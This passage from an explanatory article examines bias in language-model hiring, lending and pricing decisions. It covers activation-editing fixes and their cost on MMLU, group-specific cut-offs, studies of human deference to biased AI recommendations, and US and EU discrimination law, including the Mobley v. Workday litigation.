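The product v · u measures how far v lies along the direction. Suppose an activation list had only two numbers, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 6. The White version of a résumé gives (5, 10), which lies at 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. That is 5 more than b, so the edit subtracts 5 × u, or (3, 4), and leaves (2, 6). The Black version gives (−1, 2), which lies at 1. That is 5 less than b, so the edit adds (3, 4) and also leaves (2, 6). The rest of the model then processes both versions identically.

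Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and groups may differ in ways that one direction doesn't capture. Even so, in realistic settings, the edit always reduced the gaps in the four open models to less than 2.5 percentage points, and typically to less than 1.

The edit also reduced a bias that name-blinding would miss. In résumés without names, the models preferred applicants affiliated with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, to those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. Because the researchers had built the edit from scenarios that did not mention the colleges, its effect on this preference suggests that the colleges and the names influenced the models through a shared representation of race.

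The cost in general ability varied. The table shows scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

Moving activations to the halfway point was important because the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers when the researchers set the activations to zero along the direction instead.

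Such an edit requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that uses GPT or Claude through a web service would need the developer to make it. The tests covered two races, two genders and one industry, and usually left out a detailed job description. Karvonen and Marks also cite a less successful attempt by Nguyen and Tan, in which removing race from two smaller models cut bias by about half but carried over poorly to differently worded prompts.

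A model whose outputs are equal across groups may still need checking. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences between groups in hiring rates, but it did find differences in the models' internal measure of expertise. A new prompt might cause such a difference to affect decisions, much as the company details did in Karvonen and Marks's study. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a way to check for this in credit decisions, by shifting a model's activations from one racial group's average towards the other's and counting how many decisions change.

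### Separate cut-offs

The user of a scoring model can set a different cut-off for each group without changing the model. In the hiring example, the biased model scored qualified people 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B. If the employer takes the top 250 people from each group, it interviews 250 qualified people from each instead of 500 from group A. This corrects any bias that lowers a whole group's scores. It doesn't help people whom the model ranks at the bottom of their own group because of a proxy, and it requires the employer to treat applicants differently because of their group.

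Separate cut-offs don't harm the employer in this example, since everyone it interviews is qualified either way. But a test on the old records would show a loss, because the managers would have hired 400 of the 500 people from group A and only 350 of the mixed 500. When the labels are biased, part of the measured loss from fairness may therefore not be real.

If the scores are accurate, making decisions fairer involves a trade-off. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) examined the release of defendants before trial, also with data from Broward County. The rule that best protected public safety used the same cut-off for everyone, while several definitions of fairness called for cut-offs that depended on race. The paper found that the trade-off between safety and these kinds of fairness can be large.

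### Human review

A human reviewer could in principle catch bias from any source. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the 528-person experiment mentioned earlier. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates for a job. Two qualified candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone who rejected the fifth had to choose more people from one group than from the other.

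The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. The moderate versions copied or reversed the preferences of real embedding models, and the severe versions recommended only one group. The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured White candidates for well-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | AI favoured White candidates | People favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
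| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-White | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately anti-White | 26% | 25% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Only non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People followed the AI's recommendations almost exactly when the bias was moderate, and resisted only a little when it was extreme. Even people who called the recommendations poor were swayed by them. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates, these people were 45 percentage points less likely to prefer White candidates.

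The experiment probably exaggerates how much an expert would defer to a model. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants had no strong reason to reject a recommendation, and most had little or no experience of hiring. But experience may not prevent deference. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI tended to accept its feedback. In the hospital case, doctors corrected little of the risk score's bias.

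Wilson and colleagues also tried a form of bias training, in which some participants first took an implicit association test. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. These participants then chose candidates who went against the stereotype about 13% more often. The result is promising but only tentative, because no individual comparison was statistically significant.

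Jobindex provides better evidence for human review. Its software recommends 100 candidates for each job, and a recruiter can use the list or skip it before searching the database. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. They divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men, so a ratio of 1 means recruiters contacted women and men at the same rate.

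| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top recommendations) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |

The candidates recruiters picked from the list had a ratio of 0.79, and those they then found by searching had a ratio of 0.88, both better than the list's own ratio.

The recruiters chose when to use the list, partly according to how hard a job looked, so the list may not explain the difference between 0.81 and 0.85. The ratios also don't account for qualifications or for the kinds of jobs that men and women want, so a ratio of 1 is not necessarily fair. Still, unlike the reviewers in Wilson's experiment, Jobindex's recruiters looked at about 106 CVs per job and could find people the software had missed, which even a careful reviewer can't do from a shortlist alone.

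Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short because people can't adequately spot AI bias in their own decisions. The Danish results suggest that a better rule would also give reviewers enough time and an independent way to search. Both would use up much of the labour that automation saves.

### Is a model easier to correct than people?

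A biased model may still be easier to correct than a biased workforce. An auditor can test the model by submitting the same file under a thousand names, and a developer can then change it once and affect every later decision. An employer with biased recruiters would have to retrain each one, and the training might not last.

Human screening also sets a low standard for algorithms to meet. Li and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters for software jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé, and a research review that concluded expert judgement is almost never more accurate than a mechanical rule. They add that researchers know less about how limiting human judgement affects diversity.

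The hospital risk score is the best example for this argument, but correcting it depended on unusual access to the model and its data. Employers who rent a language model rarely have that much access. They can test its outputs, but a model that shows no bias in one test may show it when the company description changes, and they have to repeat the test whenever the developer replaces the model.

Reducing bias also depends on who is able to correct it. Wang and colleagues point out that human discrimination is concentrated among a minority of employers, so regulators can deal with it firm by firm. But the advantages for women and Black candidates appeared in nearly all the post-trained models they tested, so an employer that switches supplier may get much the same bias. A developer's correction would reach all its customers at once, but an overcorrection would also affect them all.

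## Who is legally responsible for a biased decision?

In the United States, an employer is responsible for its hiring decisions even when software makes them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge also let job applicants sue a company that supplies such software, although no court has yet found that its tools discriminated. The law offers less protection against biased prices and contract terms, because claims about them more often require proof that someone meant to discriminate.

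### Bias without intent

A disparate treatment claim normally requires intent, and inherited bias seldom provides evidence of it. A developer may train a model on old hiring records without knowing that the managers marked down one group, and an employer that rents the model knows even less. The federal appeals court that covers California has held that an employer's knowing that a policy harms a group is not enough to prove intent. So if an employer kept using a tool after reading an audit that showed it rejects too many Black applicants, that alone would not prove intentional discrimination.

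A paired audit can produce stronger evidence because it can show that a name changed the outcome. But courts look for the purpose of a person or company, and they have not yet settled whether a model's reaction to a name can count as a purpose.

### How a disparate impact claim proceeds

A disparate impact claim doesn't require intent. The theory comes from the 1971 case *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and the company had not shown that the requirements measured ability to do the work. The Supreme Court ruled against the company regardless of its intentions. Congress later wrote the doctrine into statute, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts.

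The claimant first has to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disparity. Suppose a screening tool advances 300 of 1,000 White applicants and 200 of 1,000 Black applicants. The ratio of the two rates is 0.67, below the 0.8 that American guidelines treat as a warning sign, and chance would almost never produce such a gap in groups this large. If the tool had advanced six of 20 White applicants and four of 20 Black applicants, the ratio would be the same, but the gap could easily be due to chance. A rejected applicant sees only one decision, so claimants usually need the employer's records to prove their case at this stage.

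The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude more women than men. A firm could defend that rule for people who move heavy goods but not for its accountants. With a scoring model, the employer needs evidence that high scorers do the job better, not just that the model accurately predicts past managers' decisions.

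Even if the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that serves the employer's needs but that the employer refuses to adopt. A software developer can often look for one with little effort by training several models on the same records and comparing them. But the parties may disagree about whether an alternative is good enough. In the study by Li and colleagues, for example, the model that selected more Black and Hispanic applicants also chose somewhat fewer people whom the company would have hired. An employer could argue that this loss is too great.

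### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's tools, and all of them had rejected him. One was a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. His résumé listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college for men, which could reveal his race and approximate age.

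The case partly concerns inherited bias. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, so the AI may reproduce their biases. Workday disputes this.

Workday argued that it only sells software and that discrimination law did not apply to it. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument. Federal employment discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and she held that a company becomes such an agent when employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. The agent here is Workday, not its software, and the rule is the same whether the company uses people or AI to perform the function. A company that sells spreadsheets is not an agent, even if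 an employer uses one to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that knows its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college and sells it to employers without telling them. The lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if vendors could not be liable as agents, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in such a case.

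The court allowed Mobley's disparate impact claims to continue but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. It also rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, since he had found the job advertisements himself.

At this stage, a court assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they make a plausible case. Lin found Mobley's record of rejections plausible evidence of a disparity, but it would be weak proof at trial. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting system in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would receive no offers. The real share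 must be higher, because some applicants are weaker than others. With so many applicants, some would have a record like Mobley's even without discrimination, so the plaintiffs need to compare groups.

In May 2025, Lin let applicants over 40 join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Three more plaintiffs later joined Mobley and added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law.

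On June 22, 2026, Lin refused to dismiss the California claims, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Workday had objected that some plaintiffs were from other states, but Lin held that California law could apply to them because the company allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also held that under that law, a vendor is directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable too.

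The same ruling let one plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, argue that the tools infer poor health from proxies such as medical leave. Lin dismissed a new claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. Workday told HR Dive that the claims were false, that its customers control their hiring, and that its technology considers only qualifications.

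In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent all similar applicants in a class action. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked Judge Lin to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people, because each employer chooses whether to turn those features on. It adds that plaintiffs reported being rejected or hearing nothing both from the 112 employers that had used one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

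That comparison weakens any inference from rejections alone. But most applications fail everywhere, so the tools could have reduced one group's chances without changing a typical applicant's experience. The available data may not be enough to settle this for age. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the records they obtained do not include it.

The plaintiffs also can't see Workday's tests for bias. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the company's testing data because its lawyers had curated it, Maatman and colleagues report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Lin is due to hear both of Workday's November arguments on March 9, 2027. She has ruled on which claims may continue, but not yet on whether the tools treated anyone unfairly.

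### When a correction discriminates

An employer that finds a disparity can't always remove it by treating groups differently. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that took the top 250 applicants from each racial group, as in the earlier example of separate cut-offs, would probably break this rule.

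In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a whole exam. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion test for firefighters because White candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate impact claim. The court ruled that discarding the results was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

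Changing a model to reduce bias carries less legal risk if the change is made before anyone applies and the finished model treats every applicant by the same rule. Training a model on a better label is the clearest example. Editing a model's internal representation of race is harder to classify, because the developer uses race to build the edit, but the edit then hides race from every decision. Courts have said little about such methods.

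Overcorrection can also lead to lawsuits. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups don't need to meet a higher standard of proof than anyone else. A White man could therefore challenge the preference for women and Black candidates that Wang and colleagues found in post-trained models, although he would have the same difficulty proving intent as Mobley.

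Older Supreme Court decisions allow some voluntary affirmative action plans. In July 2026, however, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, withdrew its 1979 guidelines on such plans. Former officials quoted by FindLaw point out that the court has not overturned those decisions, but warn that employers who adopt new plans now face more legal risk.

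### Federal policy since 2025

The federal government has largely stopped supporting disparate impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as they could. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC previously supported Mobley's case against Workday, citing AI guidance it later deleted.

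On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department published an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. It argued that the guidelines make employers liable for unequal outcomes regardless of intent, and so push them to discriminate by race to avoid lawsuits. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes a passage in which the department would impose liability only when a disparity gives rise to "a strong inference of intentional discrimination". Under that rule, most inherited bias would go unpunished, because it can produce a large disparity that nobody intended.

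Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a law firm's client note, states that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable. Ogletree Deakins, another law firm, explains that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring claims under Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. It adds that the EEOC plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines on employee selection, which would remove a safe harbour for employers that have validated their tests but leave the statutory claim in place.

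Employers now have to decide whether to keep testing their tools for bias. Ogletree Deakins warns that statistics that once supported a disparate impact claim may now serve as evidence of intentional discrimination. An employer that finds a gap between groups therefore creates a record that could be used against it. If it stops testing, however, it still risks private lawsuits and would have less evidence to defend its tool.

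### Loans and other prices

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating on grounds that include race, sex and age. For almost 50 years, the regulation that implements it recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The bureau now holds that the Act does not allow disparate impact claims. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* argues that this contradicts decades of decisions by Congress, courts and regulators. It is unclear which view courts will accept.

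Mortgage applicants can also use the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans as well as rentals. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that the Act allows disparate impact claims, so a borrower could use it to challenge a model like the ones that denied more loans in minority neighbourhoods. The Act does not cover car loans, so it would not help someone who paid too much for one.

Lenders must also give applicants specific reasons for a denial. A model that often answers "other", as Mistral-7B did in the mortgage tests, could cause a lender to break this rule even if the model approved all groups at the same rate.

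For ordinary goods, some states have started by requiring disclosure. Since November 2025, a New York law has required many sellers to say, next to the price, when an algorithm set it using the customer's personal data. The notice may prompt customers to compare offers, but it doesn't show which data raised the price or what other people paid, so customers still can't tell whether their group pays more.

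### Negotiated contracts

The main federal protection in negotiation is section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866. It gives everyone the same right to make contracts that White citizens have, and it covers the terms of a deal as well as a refusal to deal. A Black customer can sue under it if a car dealer charges them more because of race.

Section 1981 requires proof of intent, so Lin dismissed Mobley's claim under it along with his other claims of intentional discrimination. In 2020, the Supreme Court ruled that a claimant must also show that the outcome would have been different but for race. A paired audit could provide good evidence of this, but the customer would still have to show that the firm behind the agent intended to discriminate.

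The section also doesn't cover sex. If a woman accepts a lower salary because a chatbot advised her to ask for less, she might have a claim against her employer under the Equal Pay Act, which doesn't require intent. The employer could try to show that something other than sex explains the difference in pay. Suing the chatbot's developer would be much harder, because it did not employ her or set her pay.

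Discrimination law doesn't help a firm whose agent overpays because of a high opening offer. The firm will usually have to honour the contract if it gave the agent authority to agree to a price. Its best protection is to limit that authority beforehand.

### State and city rules

Some American states and cities have rules specifically about AI in hiring. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audits compare selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. State auditors criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025.

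Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. The postcode ban would address the use of neighbourhood in the earlier hiring example. Mills also reports that a Connecticut law, in effect since October 2026, prevents employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

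In 2024, Colorado passed a broader law requiring both the developers and the users of AI in important decisions, including hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The state postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 while legislators and companies argued over a rewrite. In December 2025, President Trump singled out the law for criticism in an order directing federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. The 2024 text may therefore no longer reflect what Colorado requires.

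### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness, or set prices for life and health insurance. Systems that decide the terms of someone's employment are also high-risk, and these could include an agent that negotiates salaries. Ordinary retail pricing and negotiation with suppliers are not on the high-risk list.

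Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training data for likely biases and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed here (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

Europe's older discrimination laws still apply during the delay. They prohibit indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A rejected applicant in the EU can already bring a claim under these laws without proving intent, but may have trouble getting the data to support it.
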